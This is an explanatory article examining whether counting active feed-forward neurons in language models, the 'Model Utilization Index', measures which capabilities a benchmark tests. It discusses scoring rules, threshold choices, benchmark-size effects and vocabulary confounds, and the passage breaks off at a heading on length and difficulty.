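# Neuron activation as a measure of which capabilities a benchmark tests

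## Benchmarks, capabilities and neurons

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. The result is usually a single score, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly, which does not show how many different abilities the questions required. Since 2025, some researchers have tried to measure that breadth by recording which of the model's neurons (small computing units within the network) are active on each question and counting the distinct ones. They treat the count as a measure of how many of the model's capabilities the benchmark tests.

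If that reading is right, testers could use the count to check whether a new benchmark tests anything that an older one does not, and which questions they could drop without narrowing the test. They would not have to list abilities beforehand. The idea resembles neuron coverage, a count that software engineers use to look for faults in neural networks, but the claim about capabilities is different and needs its own evidence.

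### What a benchmark's name leaves out

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems, shows why a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K as its worked example. The review defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Each problem is an item, and the items are a sample of the many more problems that someone could have written. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can observe directly.

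The label "mathematics" covers only part of what a GSM8K item requires. The benchmark's creators attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a solver must also calculate correctly. Such mixtures are common. In the review, 61.2% of benchmarks defined their phenomenon as a composite, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended.

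Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tested which abilities a model depends on to answer benchmark questions. They had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities, located the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that mattered most to each ability, and set the top 1.024% of them to zero. They then ran ten benchmarks on the damaged model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, GSM8K depended most on recalling stored knowledge and understanding how things in a passage relate to one another, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, despite its name, depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes. These profiles call for some caution because the effects can be small (zeroing the quantitative-reasoning weights lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%) and weights that matter to one ability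 may also matter to others.

Benchmarks with different labels can also test overlapping capabilities. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 benchmarks using 32 models. For each benchmark, it identified the words in ordinary text whose predictability to a model best forecast that model's score. Two benchmarks overlap by this measure if models that predict one benchmark's words poorly also tend to predict the other's poorly. Logic benchmarks overlapped with instruction-following benchmarks more than some benchmarks with a shared purpose overlapped with each other. Comparing scores directly was less informative. Scores on the history questions in MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, correlated more closely with scores on MMLU's chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark, possibly in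 part because the MMLU questions share a format.

The two methods sometimes give conflicting results. Wu and colleagues found that programming benchmarks were the most self-contained kind, whereas Kim and colleagues found that they drew on the widest range of abilities. There is therefore no settled answer to check a neuron count against.

### Three meanings of "exercises a capability"

A capability, or ability, is something a model can do across many items, regardless of which ones a test contains. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from performance. They graded items by how much knowledge of natural science each demands, on a scale from 0 to 5 and above, and defined a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. One large Llama model had an ability of 4.3 and an accuracy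 of 62% on the items they used. If they had repeated the hardest of those items 500 times, the model's accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3.

Saying that a benchmark item "exercises" a capability can mean that the item requires the capability, that a model uses it on the item, or that the score shows whether the model has it.

Requiring an ability is a property of a benchmark item. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks for 18 kinds of demand. They found that a set of civil service examination questions, which its makers describe as a test of logical reasoning, also required considerable competence in nearly all the other kinds. *Capability coverage*, which researchers hope to estimate by counting neurons, is the range of distinct abilities that a benchmark's items require.

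Use, by contrast, happens inside a particular model. Given the same GSM8K problem, one model may work through the arithmetic while another retrieves an answer from its training data. Models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same type, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that GSM8K items had leaked into training data. A record of active neurons can at best be evidence of use.

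What a score reveals about a model depends on how hard the item is for that model. In an example adapted from Zhou and colleagues, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands them at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, and the failure points to the second ability, which is at level 2 when the item demands level 4. The item also requires a little of the third ability, the model's strongest, and the model may well use it, but the wrong answer gives no information about it. The scoring rule can make scores even harder to interpret. If a tester puts ten easy additions into one item and accepts only a perfect result, scores fall even though the additions require no more arithmetic skill than they did separately.

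### Inside a feed-forward layer

Researchers count neurons in the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each position in the text, it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the *residual stream*. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately.

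1. The layer takes the input vector x from the residual stream.
2. A first matrix multiplies x and produces a longer vector, typically four times as long. Each number in the longer vector measures how well x matches one stored pattern, kᵢ, in the matrix.
3. An activation function, σ, then transforms each number separately, usually shrinking negative values to zero or close to it.
4. The results are the hidden units, hᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x). From here on, "neuron" means one such hidden unit.
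5. A second matrix brings the vector back to its original length. It holds one vector vᵢ for each neuron, so the output is a sum: h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ.
6. The layer adds this sum to the residual stream.
7. After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

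The sum in step 5 makes it feasible to count neurons. A researcher can multiply a single neuron's share, hᵢvᵢ, by the unembedding matrix to see how much that neuron raises or lowers the score of any token. This calculation measures only the neuron's direct effect on the output and leaves out its effect through later layers.

Llama and Mistral models have a slightly different layer, which *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) describes. Two matrices multiply the input separately. One result passes through the activation function and acts as a gate, which the layer multiplies, number by number, with the other result. Each neuron's value is therefore a product of two factors, and a researcher who wants to measure its influence may have to choose between them. Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers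 with 11,008 hidden units each, or 352,256 neurons in all.

### From stored facts to stored skills

The view that these units store knowledge goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). That paper pointed out that the equation of a feed-forward layer is almost identical to that of a key-value memory, which compares an input with a set of stored keys and returns a blend of the values attached to the best matches. In the steps above, kᵢ is a key and vᵢ is its value. The paper conjectured that each key captures some pattern in the text, and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still offers knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what the layer does.

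Others then looked for the neurons behind particular facts. Chen and colleagues recount how Dai and colleagues, in 2022, gave BERT, an early transformer, sentences with a gap, such as "Paris is the capital of". For each neuron they raised its value step by step from zero to the value w̄ that it has in normal operation, and added up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

attribution = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄)/∂w] dα

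Neurons whose attribution passed a threshold were called "knowledge neurons" for that fact. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) extended the search from facts to tasks. It described "skill neurons", whose activations predict the correct label of an input. These activations are measured on trained strings of numbers that replace a written prompt. The evidence suggested that skill neurons mostly form during a model's initial training rather than in later fine-tuning. The method covered only classification tasks.

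All of this work starts from a known fact or task and looks for the neurons that matter to it. Using a count of active neurons to measure capabilities requires the opposite inference, from neurons to abilities that nobody has named, and the evidence supports this inference less well. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues found single concepts spread over many neurons. The count would therefore be one for five abilities that share a neuron, but five for a single ability that occupies five neurons.

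In their own experiments, they also had to filter out neurons that were not specific to a question. They searched Llama-2-7B for the neurons specific to each of 552 high-school exam questions, and ended with about 13 per question on average. They discounted neurons that recurred across questions and removed "common neurons" altogether. The common neurons represented things like "the", "and", punctuation marks and the option letters A and B. They were active on a wide range of inputs and had no particular connection with biology or geography.

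### The argument for counting neurons

In *Model Utility Law*, Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025) introduced *activation coverage*, the share of a model's neurons that are active on at least one item of a benchmark. They call it the Model Utilization Index and interpret it mainly as the effort a model spends on a task, so a strong model should combine a high score with a low index. For a fixed model, they also interpret a higher index as a sign that a set of items draws on more of the model's capacities. In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) used this second interpretation to develop a method for shortening benchmarks.

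The inference from active neurons to capability coverage has four premises. None of them concerns whether answers are correct, and Wang and colleagues deliberately choose items without regard to how well models perform. The argument is therefore about what items require and what models use. It does not show whether the resulting scores reveal an ability.

1. *Abilities are localised in identifiable neurons.* Cao and colleagues present it as the accepted view in their field that a trained model's abilities are "encoded in neurons or in distinctive activation patterns across them". The second half of that phrase matters a good deal. Twenty-six letters spell any number of words, and if abilities are patterns over shared neurons, a count of the neurons is no more a count of abilities than a count of letters is a count of words.

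2. *The threshold picks out the neurons that an item uses.* A neuron usually counts as active if its score is among the highest in its layer, and Cao and colleagues describe the selected neurons as those "actually utilized" for the task. But some neurons rank highest in a layer on any input at all, including a trivial one, and a neuron may rank high only because it promotes a comma or an option letter.

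3. *More distinct active neurons mean more distinct abilities.* Wang and colleagues illustrate this with four imagined questions. Three come from network security and activate overlapping neurons, while the fourth, a legal question, activates a separate group. A tester who can keep only two questions should then keep the legal one and one of the others. The illustration assumes that different neurons reflect different abilities, when differences in wording, language or length of answer might also produce them.

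4. *What is covered in one model is covered in others.* The neurons of one model have no ready counterparts in another, so a tester who selects items with one model and then uses them on the rest has to assume that the models divide up their abilities in similar ways. Wang and colleagues appeal to "shared capabilities across models". Cao and colleagues, on the other hand, stress that the diversity of a set of items depends on the model, which would make the assumption a matter for testing in each new case.

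## How active neurons are picked and counted

Cao and colleagues compute a single percentage for a benchmark in five steps, and Wang and colleagues follow the same steps when they shorten benchmarks.

1. *Generate an answer.* The model answers every item, always choosing the most probable next token, so that the same question produces the same answer each time. The researchers stop it after 1,024 tokens, or 8,192 for models that write out long chains of reasoning. They use the model's own answer, right or wrong.
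2. *Score the neurons.* For each token in the answer, they compute a *contribution score* for every neuron: a number for how much that neuron pushed the model towards that token.
3. *Set a cut-off.* In each layer, they set a threshold that only the highest contribution scores pass. A neuron is active on an item if at least one of its scores passes.
4. *Take the union.* They combine the active neurons from all items into one set. A neuron that is active on a thousand items counts once, just like a neuron that is active on a single item.
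5. *Divide.* They divide the size of this set by the number of neurons in the model. The result is the Model Utilization Index (MUI), or activation coverage.

In symbols:

MUI(T) = |A(t₁) ∪ A(t₂) ∪ … ∪ A(tₙ)| / (N × L)

Here T is the benchmark and t₁ to tₙ are its items. A(t) is the set of neurons active on item t, ∪ joins sets without counting any member twice, and the vertical bars mean the number of members in a set. N is the number of neurons in a layer and L is the number of layers.

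Cao and colleagues first define the index as the number of capabilities that the benchmark activates divided by "the total capabilities of the model". They then replace capabilities with neurons or, in a second version, with the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. They therefore assume that each neuron can stand for one capability.

### The contribution score

With hᵢ again for a neuron's value and vᵢ for its output vector, the contribution score is

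f(i, l, y | x) = hᵢ × (vᵢ · u)

Here, i is the neuron's number within layer l, y is the next token the model writes, and x is all the text before y, meaning the question and the answer so far. The value hᵢ is the neuron's value at the last position before y, and u is the vector for y in the unembedding matrix. The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so vᵢ · u is the amount by which each unit of the neuron's value raises the score of y. If a neuron has the value 2 and each unit raises the score of the token "7" by 0.3, its contribution score for "7" is 0.6.

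A neuron gets a high contribution score only for raising the score of the token the model wrote. A neuron that lowers the score of a wrong answer the model might otherwise give may be just as important to getting the item right, but this doesn't raise its contribution score. A neuron can also have a high contribution score without changing any token's probability. This happens when it raises every token's score by the same amount, because probabilities depend only on the differences between token scores.

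The formula covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so it probably misses the largest share of what neurons do in the early layers. The cut-off is set separately for each layer, so early layers still supply as many active neurons as late ones, but early neurons are picked for their direct effect, which may be the smaller part of what they do.

Cao and colleagues write the formula for a layer without a gate, but some models, such as Llama models, have gated layers. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from Chen, Dejl and Toni) applies the definition to gated layers by putting only the gate into hᵢ and leaving out the other factor. If that factor is negative, the neuron's real effect on the token has the opposite sign from its contribution score, and the neuron may count as active for a token whose score it lowered. The paper gives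 no figure for how often this happens.

### Where the cut-off falls

Nearly every neuron has some non-zero score for nearly every token, so the number of active neurons depends on where researchers draw the line. Cao and colleagues describe four ways to draw it:

- *Layer-wise top-k* passes the k highest scores in each layer, where k is a fixed number. Software testers had been using a similar rule, top-k neuron coverage, since 2018.
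- *Layer-wise top-k per cent* sets k as a percentage of the neurons in a layer. Both Cao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use this rule in their main experiments, with a quota of 0.1%.
- *Global top-k* ranks the scores from all layers together and passes the k highest.
- *Fraction of the maximum* passes every score that reaches a given fraction of the highest score in its layer. Dai and colleagues used this rule in their search for knowledge neurons.

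A quota can also be applied to different sets of scores, because each neuron has a separate score for each token in an answer. Wang and colleagues rank all of a layer's scores for one answer, across every neuron and token, in a single list from highest to lowest. For a layer with N neurons, the cut-off is the score at position N × 0.1%, rounded down to a whole number.

For example, suppose the quota is two and a model with one layer of five neurons writes a two-token answer. The neurons' contribution scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.3 for the first token, and 0.8, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second.

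In the pooled list, the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.8. Both belong to neuron 1, so one neuron is active and the index is 20%. If the researcher instead takes the top two neurons at each token and then combines them, the first token selects neurons 1 and 5 and the second selects neurons 1 and 3. Three neurons are then active, and the index is 60%. Other rules give other results:

| Rule | Active neurons | Index |
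|---|---|---|
| Top two scores, with both tokens pooled | 1 | 20% |
| Top two at each token, then combined | 1, 3, 5 | 60% |
| Top two after adding up each neuron's scores over the answer | 1, 3 | 40% |
| At least 95% of the highest score | 1 | 20% |
| At least 50% of the highest score | 1, 3 | 40% |

In real models, counting a fixed number of neurons instead of a percentage can change which of two models has the higher index. Fifteen neurons are 0.136% of a layer in Llama-2-7B but only 0.105% of a layer in Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are wider, so a fixed quota of fifteen favours Llama-2-7B. On MMLU, Cao and colleagues' 0.1% rule gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an index of 18.0% and Llama-2-7B-Chat 17.6%. With fifteen neurons per layer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 18.7% and Llama-2-7B-Chat had 21.3%.

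Cao and colleagues chose a percentage to keep the index independent of model size, but it does so only partly. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and the Llama-based chatbot Vicuna had nearly the same MMLU index as the 7-billion-parameter versions. However, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had an index of 31.1%, against 17.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The larger Qwen model also answered more questions correctly (77.2% against 71.3%), which conflicts with Cao and colleagues' proposal that a low index is a sign of strength.

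A layer-wise quota selects the same number of neurons from every layer, regardless of how much the layer contributes to the answer. A global ranking selects more neurons from layers with large scores and can select none from others. With a threshold set at a fraction of each layer's maximum score, the number selected varies. A neuron that far outscores the rest of its layer may be the only one to pass, while hundreds may pass if the scores are close together. But even this rule doesn't account for the overall strength of the scores, since doubling every score also doubles the maximum.

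Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, used a much stricter quota of five neurons per layer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of their two models, this is about 0.035% of a layer's neurons. They also ranked neurons by their raw values, hᵢ, without considering which token each neuron favoured. Both they and Cao and colleagues chose their quotas by switching off the selected neurons and measuring how far the model's accuracy fell.

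### At most 448 neurons per item

Pooling the tokens puts a low limit on how many neurons a single item can activate. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. A quota of 0.1%, rounded down, gives 14 places per layer, so one item can activate at most 448 neurons, or 0.098% of the total, regardless of how strong the activations are or how long the answer is.

This calculation is correct only if all the tokens of an answer compete for the same 14 places. Wang and colleagues state in their appendix that they do. Cao and colleagues' formula collects the scores in the same way, but they call the calculation "token-level" in a note, which could mean that each token has its own cut-off. They contrast it with adding up a neuron's scores over the whole answer, so they more probably mean that the list contains scores for single tokens. Chen and colleagues, who share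 two authors with both papers, also describe the earlier rule as merging neurons across the sequence.

The published counts also fit this reading. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, activated 1.5% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or about 6,900. If every token had its own 448 places, about fifteen tokens with different top neurons would be enough to reach that number, and 164 programs contain thousands of tokens. Replacing the 0.1% quota with a fixed quota of fifteen places raised this model's index only slightly on every benchmark, as expected if 0.1% meant fourteen places. If the quota had been 0.1% of all the scores in the list, it would have grown with the length of the answer, and the two sets of results would have differed much more. The limit of 448 should hold as long as the researchers' software follows their published formulas.

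Short answers can therefore activate more neurons than long ones. When an answer is a single token, each neuron has only one score, so the 14 highest scores in a layer must belong to 14 different neurons and the item reaches the full 448. In a longer answer, one neuron can take several places. In the example, the first token alone would have made two neurons active, and the second reduced the number to one. In an answer of 100 tokens, each layer has about 1.4 million scores for its 14 places. A model that replies with only "C" may have more active neurons on that item than a model that works through a page of algebra to get the same letter.

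The rule also discards the strength of activation. If every contribution score for an item were ten times as high, the same neurons would count as active. The overlap between items, however, can vary widely from one benchmark to another. If all the items in a benchmark had the same 448 top neurons, the index would stay at 0.098% however many items there were, but if no two items shared a top neuron, 1,024 items could activate every neuron in the model. The index therefore mainly measures how much items differ in their top neurons.

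A trivial sum and a difficult proof both get 448 places, so the count cannot show that the proof took more work. This fits poorly with Cao and colleagues' interpretation of the index as effort. Wang and colleagues rely on an interpretation of it as breadth, which fits better because breadth is about differences between items.

Chen and colleagues avoid the limit by giving each token its own cut-off. To save computing time, they first narrow each layer to its 64 highest scores at each token. They then take the 500 highest-scoring neurons across all layers and combine the sets from every token. The maximum count for an answer therefore rises by 500 with each token, up to the total number of neurons in the model. They used the count to choose among 64 answers to the same question, so they needed it to differ between answers. When they added a pooled quota of 2,000 over the whole answer, the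 counts for correct and incorrect answers became harder to tell apart.

### Changing the score

Cao and colleagues repeated their measurements with other contribution scores. The simplest is the neuron's raw value, hᵢ. Another is integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons. Cao and colleagues approximated it by raising each value in ten steps. They also tried adding up a neuron's scores over the whole response before applying the cut-off, as in the third row of the table above.

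The size of the index depends heavily on these choices. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an index of 18.0% with the standard contribution score, 9.1% with raw values and ten places per layer, and 6.5% with integrated gradients and a cut-off at 95% of the maximum. Saying that a benchmark "uses 18% of the model" is therefore meaningless without the rule used to pick and count neurons, and only indexes computed under the same rule can be usefully compared.

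Some comparisons do not hold when the rule changes. Cao and colleagues report that the relation they found between a low index and good performance remains "largely intact" when they replace the probing method, with a preliminary average Pearson correlation of 0.78, but that more models become outliers. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line and reaches 1 for a perfect fit. In their appendix, they also give an average Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values, of 0.921 between the indices from other methods and their own. They do not explain how the two averages relate.

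Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an outlier among the five models that appear in both sets of published results. With the standard contribution score, it had the second-lowest MMLU index of the five, at 17.7%, almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With raw values, it had the highest, at 19.6%, more than twice the figure for the Llama model. Anyone who read a low index as a sign of strength would have ranked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct second of the five by the standard score and last by raw values.

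Comparisons between benchmarks in a single model matter more for capability coverage and look steadier. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU had about five times the index of GSM8K with either the standard score or raw values, and about seven times with integrated gradients. However, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MATH (competition problems) had the same index with the standard score, while MATH had a much higher one with integrated gradients (2.0% against 1.2%). Much of the agreement between methods arises simply because some benchmarks have far more items than others.

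### Larger benchmarks activate more neurons

Adding an item to a benchmark can never lower the number of active neurons, because the item either adds neurons that no earlier item activated or leaves the set unchanged. In Cao and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of active neurons closely follows benchmark size. The last column gives the number of active neurons per item.

| Benchmark | Content | Items | Index | Active neurons per item |
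|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | programming | 164 | 1.5% | 42 |
| MBPP | short programming tasks | 500 | 2.7% | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 1,172 | 5.0% | 20 |
| GSM8K | mathematics word problems | 1,319 | 3.5% | 12 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 5,000 | 5.0% | 5 |
| BBH | mixed reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 9.0% | 6 |
| MMLU | school and professional subjects | 14,042 | 18.0% | 6 |

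Apart from ARC-Challenge, every larger benchmark has a higher index than every smaller one. MMLU's index is twelve times HumanEval's, but MMLU also has 86 times as many items, so the ratio doesn't show that it tests twelve times as many capabilities. A tester could raise HumanEval's index by writing more programming problems, provided that each one added a few new neurons.

Dividing by the number of items does not solve the problem, because the ratio favors small benchmarks. Nearly all the neurons that a benchmark's first items activate are new, while later items mostly activate neurons already in the set. By this measure, HumanEval would be the most varied of the seven benchmarks and MMLU one of the least varied, even though MMLU covers 57 subjects and HumanEval covers one.

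A sound comparison uses equal numbers of items, drawn at random from each benchmark, and averages the index over several draws. In the table, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K come closest to having equal numbers of items. ARC-Challenge has slightly fewer items but a higher index, so its items must differ more in their top neurons. MATH has more than four times as many items as ARC-Challenge but the same index, which suggests that its items are rather alike by this measure.

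Results from Wang and colleagues make a rough comparison at equal size possible. They drew 100 items at random from each benchmark and recorded *relative coverage*, the share of the full benchmark's active neurons that the 100 items activated. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 30.1% for GSM8K, 31.6% for ARC-Challenge and 11.5% for MMLU. Multiplying these shares by the indices in the table gives the approximate index of 100 items:

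| Benchmark | Index, all items | Relative coverage of 100 items | Approximate index, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 30.1% | 1.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.0% | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| MMLU | 18.0% | 11.5% | 2.1% |

The calculation combines figures from two papers, but both used the same model and the same 0.1% quota. MMLU still leads GSM8K, as expected from a test of so many subjects, but by a factor of about two instead of about five. More than half of the apparent difference in breadth therefore came from the difference in size.

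Benchmark size also affects a limit that Cao and colleagues propose. They fitted a curve to the results of several models on six benchmarks together, all those in the first table except MMLU:

MUI = −3.534 × ln(P) + 26.049

P is the model's accuracy in per cent and ln is the natural logarithm. At an accuracy of 100%, the formula gives an index of 9.77%. The paper suggests that this may be the lowest share of its neurons that a model could be expected to use, but cautions that the value may not be precise. The six benchmarks have 14,666 items in total. With a tenth of the items, or a quota of seven places per layer instead of fourteen, every model would have had a lower index and the curve would have ended at a lower value. The 9.77% therefore depends at least as much on the questions and the quota as on the models themselves.

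Counts from equal numbers of items are comparable, but a higher count can still be interpreted in opposite ways. Ying and colleagues compiled question sets with 500 items for each combination of language and country. When they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct questions in English about everyday life in different countries, it tended to answer more accurately on the sets that activated more neurons, with a correlation of 0.95. They concluded that the model was drawing on more relevant knowledge when more neurons were active. Cao and colleagues compared different models on the same questions, and they associate a higher count with a weaker model. The two findings do not directly conflict, because the first compares sets of questions and the second compares models.

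### Abilities or vocabulary?

Some of the difference that remains at equal size may come from vocabulary, though this is an inference from the formula and not a result reported in the two main papers. The contribution score multiplies a neuron's value by vᵢ · u, which measures how much the neuron promotes a particular token. This second factor is fixed after training and doesn't depend on the question, so whenever the token "kidney" appears in an answer, it raises the scores of the same neurons. Two answers that require the same ability but use different words will therefore raise the scores of different neurons, and a benchmark whose answers cover law, anatomy and accounting will tend to activate more neurons than one whose answers are mostly digits and equals signs.

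An example from Wang and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. They took a GSM8K problem about the ages of John and Jim and looked for the items whose active neurons were most and least similar to it. The most similar was a problem about the ages of Liam and Vince, and the least similar was about the cost of tiling a kitchen floor. They label the first two as linear equations and the third as a calculation of area, which suggests that the active neurons depend on the mathematics. But the two age problems also share the words "twice", "old" and "now", none of which appear in the tiling problem, so the similarity could reflect either the mathematics or the wording.

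The results with raw values are evidence against the strongest form of this suspicion. Raw values leave out the factor vᵢ · u, which favours certain neurons for each token, yet the ratio between MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed. If that factor were the main reason for MMLU's high index, the ratio should have fallen. Vocabulary could still affect the index in another way, since a neuron's raw value depends on the words the model has just read and written.

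Ying and colleagues' experiment suggests that this second route may be important. They asked the same questions in English and in one of six other languages, and computed what share of the neurons active in the other language were inactive in English. When the questions concerned a country where that language is spoken, the share averaged 57% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 66% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ying and colleagues attribute this to knowledge specific to a language and its culture, which the model may not fully reach when asked in English. But many of these neurons may process words in the other language, whatever the question is about. Translating a question changes it far more than replacing its nouns, so the effect within one language is probably smaller. Researchers could measure it by rewriting the same word problems with different names and objects and counting the active neurons again.

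## Whether coverage follows subject, difficulty and correctness

If activation coverage measures capability coverage, it should rise when a set of items requires more abilities and change little when the items differ only in other ways. Researchers have tested this by comparing coverage with each item's benchmark, subject, length and difficulty grade, and with whether the model answered it correctly. These tests are observational, so they can show that coverage varies with one of these properties but not what causes the relationship.

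### Mixing abilities and subjects

Cao and colleagues grouped their seven benchmarks under three abilities: mathematics and reasoning, coding, and general tasks. They drew 600, 900 or 1,200 items at random from one group or from several, and measured the coverage of each draw in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Comparing draws of equal size removes the effect of benchmark size. Coverage rose as they mixed more abilities. It rose slowly when they added coding to mathematics and quickly when they combined less similar abilities. About 600 items from all three groups had roughly the same coverage as 1,200 from a single group. (The single group was presumably not coding, because the coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, have only 664 items between them.) They repeated the test with the subject labels in MMLU, BBH, MATH and ARC-Challenge, and coverage also rose with the number of subjects.

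The counting rule makes a rise of this kind almost automatic. Suppose that a neuron is active on a share p of the items in one source and a share q of the items in another. If a researcher draws n items from a single source, the neuron stays inactive throughout with probability (1 − p)ⁿ for the first source or (1 − q)ⁿ for the second. If half the items come from each source, the probability is

√[(1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − q)ⁿ]

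This is the geometric mean of the two single-source probabilities, so it is never larger than their ordinary average, and it is smaller whenever p and q differ. On average, a mixture therefore covers at least as many neurons as the mean of its two sources.

The difference could be trivial. Suppose two sets of word problems require the same arithmetic, but one is about apples and the other is about trains. One neuron is active on 10% of the apple problems and none of the train problems, and another is active on 10% of the train problems and none of the apple problems. For ten apple problems, the average number of these neurons activated is 0.65, and it is the same for ten train problems. For five of each, it is 0.82, about a quarter more, although the mixed set requires no additional ability.

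The size of the rise is more informative than its direction. Coding items add little coverage to mathematics items, while general items add a lot. This difference indicates which items share their top neurons. But the general group includes MMLU, and the estimate in the previous section gave 100 MMLU items about twice the coverage of 100 GSM8K items. General items may have raised the total just because they are varied. The fairest comparison for 600 mixed items is with 600 general items rather than 1,200 mathematics items.

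### Items that share neurons

Wang and colleagues looked at single items instead of sets. They measured how far apart two items are with the *Jaccard distance*, which depends on how many active neurons the items share:

distance(s, t) = 1 − |A(s) ∩ A(t)| / |A(s) ∪ A(t)|

A(s) and A(t) are the sets of neurons active on items s and t, and ∩ keeps only the neurons in both. The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share no neurons. If each item has 448 active neurons and 224 are shared, there are 672 distinct neurons, so the distance is 1 − 224/672, or about 0.67.

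For one item from each of four benchmarks, they printed the nearest and the farthest item by this measure. Besides the GSM8K problem about ages, they gave three examples:

| Benchmark | Chosen item | Nearest item | Farthest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | a ball rolling on a frictionless surface | two girls pulling on a rope | which question about tulips science could answer |
| HellaSwag | starting a computer from a Linux disc | reinstalling Windows 7 | a woman lifting a weight |
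| MMLU | causes of market failure | negative externalities | tax accounting for a property exchange |

HellaSwag, which was not among Cao and colleagues' benchmarks, asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

The ARC-Challenge pair is the most persuasive because the questions about the ball and the rope both require reasoning about forces but share few nouns. The HellaSwag example is much weaker. Both computer items come from how-to guides and contain the same bracketed markers for headings, titles and steps, so a program could have matched them by punctuation alone. The weightlifting item is a short description of a scene with no markers. In the MMLU example, the two economics questions offer phrases as answers and the accounting question offers sums of money, so subject, ability and answer format all change together.

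Chosen examples like these can show that the nearest item is sometimes a sensible match, but not how often. Wang and colleagues do not give the distances, and the farthest of 14,042 MMLU items would probably look unrelated under almost any measure. A fuller test would find every item's nearest neighbour, count how often the two have the same label, and compare that rate with chance and with the rate for a measure based only on shared words.

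Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs*, come closer to such a comparison. They used Jaccard distances to sort unlabelled questions into clusters, picked one question from each, and put these questions and their answers in the prompt as worked examples. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 0.418 with these examples, 0.398 when a separate language model grouped the questions by meaning, and 0.388 with random examples. The spreads around these averages were 0.069 to 0.085, several times the gaps between them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding accuracies were 0.327, 0.323 and 0.325. The method also favours questions with many active neurons, so even a clear gain could not be attributed to neuron similarity alone.

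### Separating ability from topic

Comparing coverage with subject labels cannot show whether coverage follows ability or vocabulary. In existing benchmarks, ability, topic, wording and answer format mostly change together, so coverage that tracked only wording would still agree well with the labels. But these features can change separately. For example, one question about a hospital ward may require adding up doses, while another about the same ward may require working out whom "she" refers to.

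An experiment could vary them separately. Researchers would write four sets of, say, 200 items, combining one or ten abilities with one or ten settings, where a setting is a topic with its own vocabulary:

| Abilities | Settings | Coverage if it follows ability | Coverage if it follows wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | low | low |
| one | ten | low | high |
| ten | one | high | low |
| ten | ten | high | high |

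The deciding comparison is between the second and third rows. If ten abilities in one hospital ward activate clearly more neurons than one ability in ten settings, the count depends on something other than vocabulary. If the single ability in ten settings activates clearly more, a benchmark can gain coverage just by changing the setting. A result in between would show how much each factor adds.

Every item would need the same answer format, preferably a single option letter, with the letters equally common in all four sets. Researchers would cut the answer off after that letter so each item fills the same number of places in the quota. They would also match the sets for accuracy, in case the model's success affects the count. A useful baseline would keep each text but replace its question with an instruction to reply with a given letter. Any remaining coverage would come from reading the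 text and writing the letter, without the ability the original question was meant to require.

### Length and difficulty

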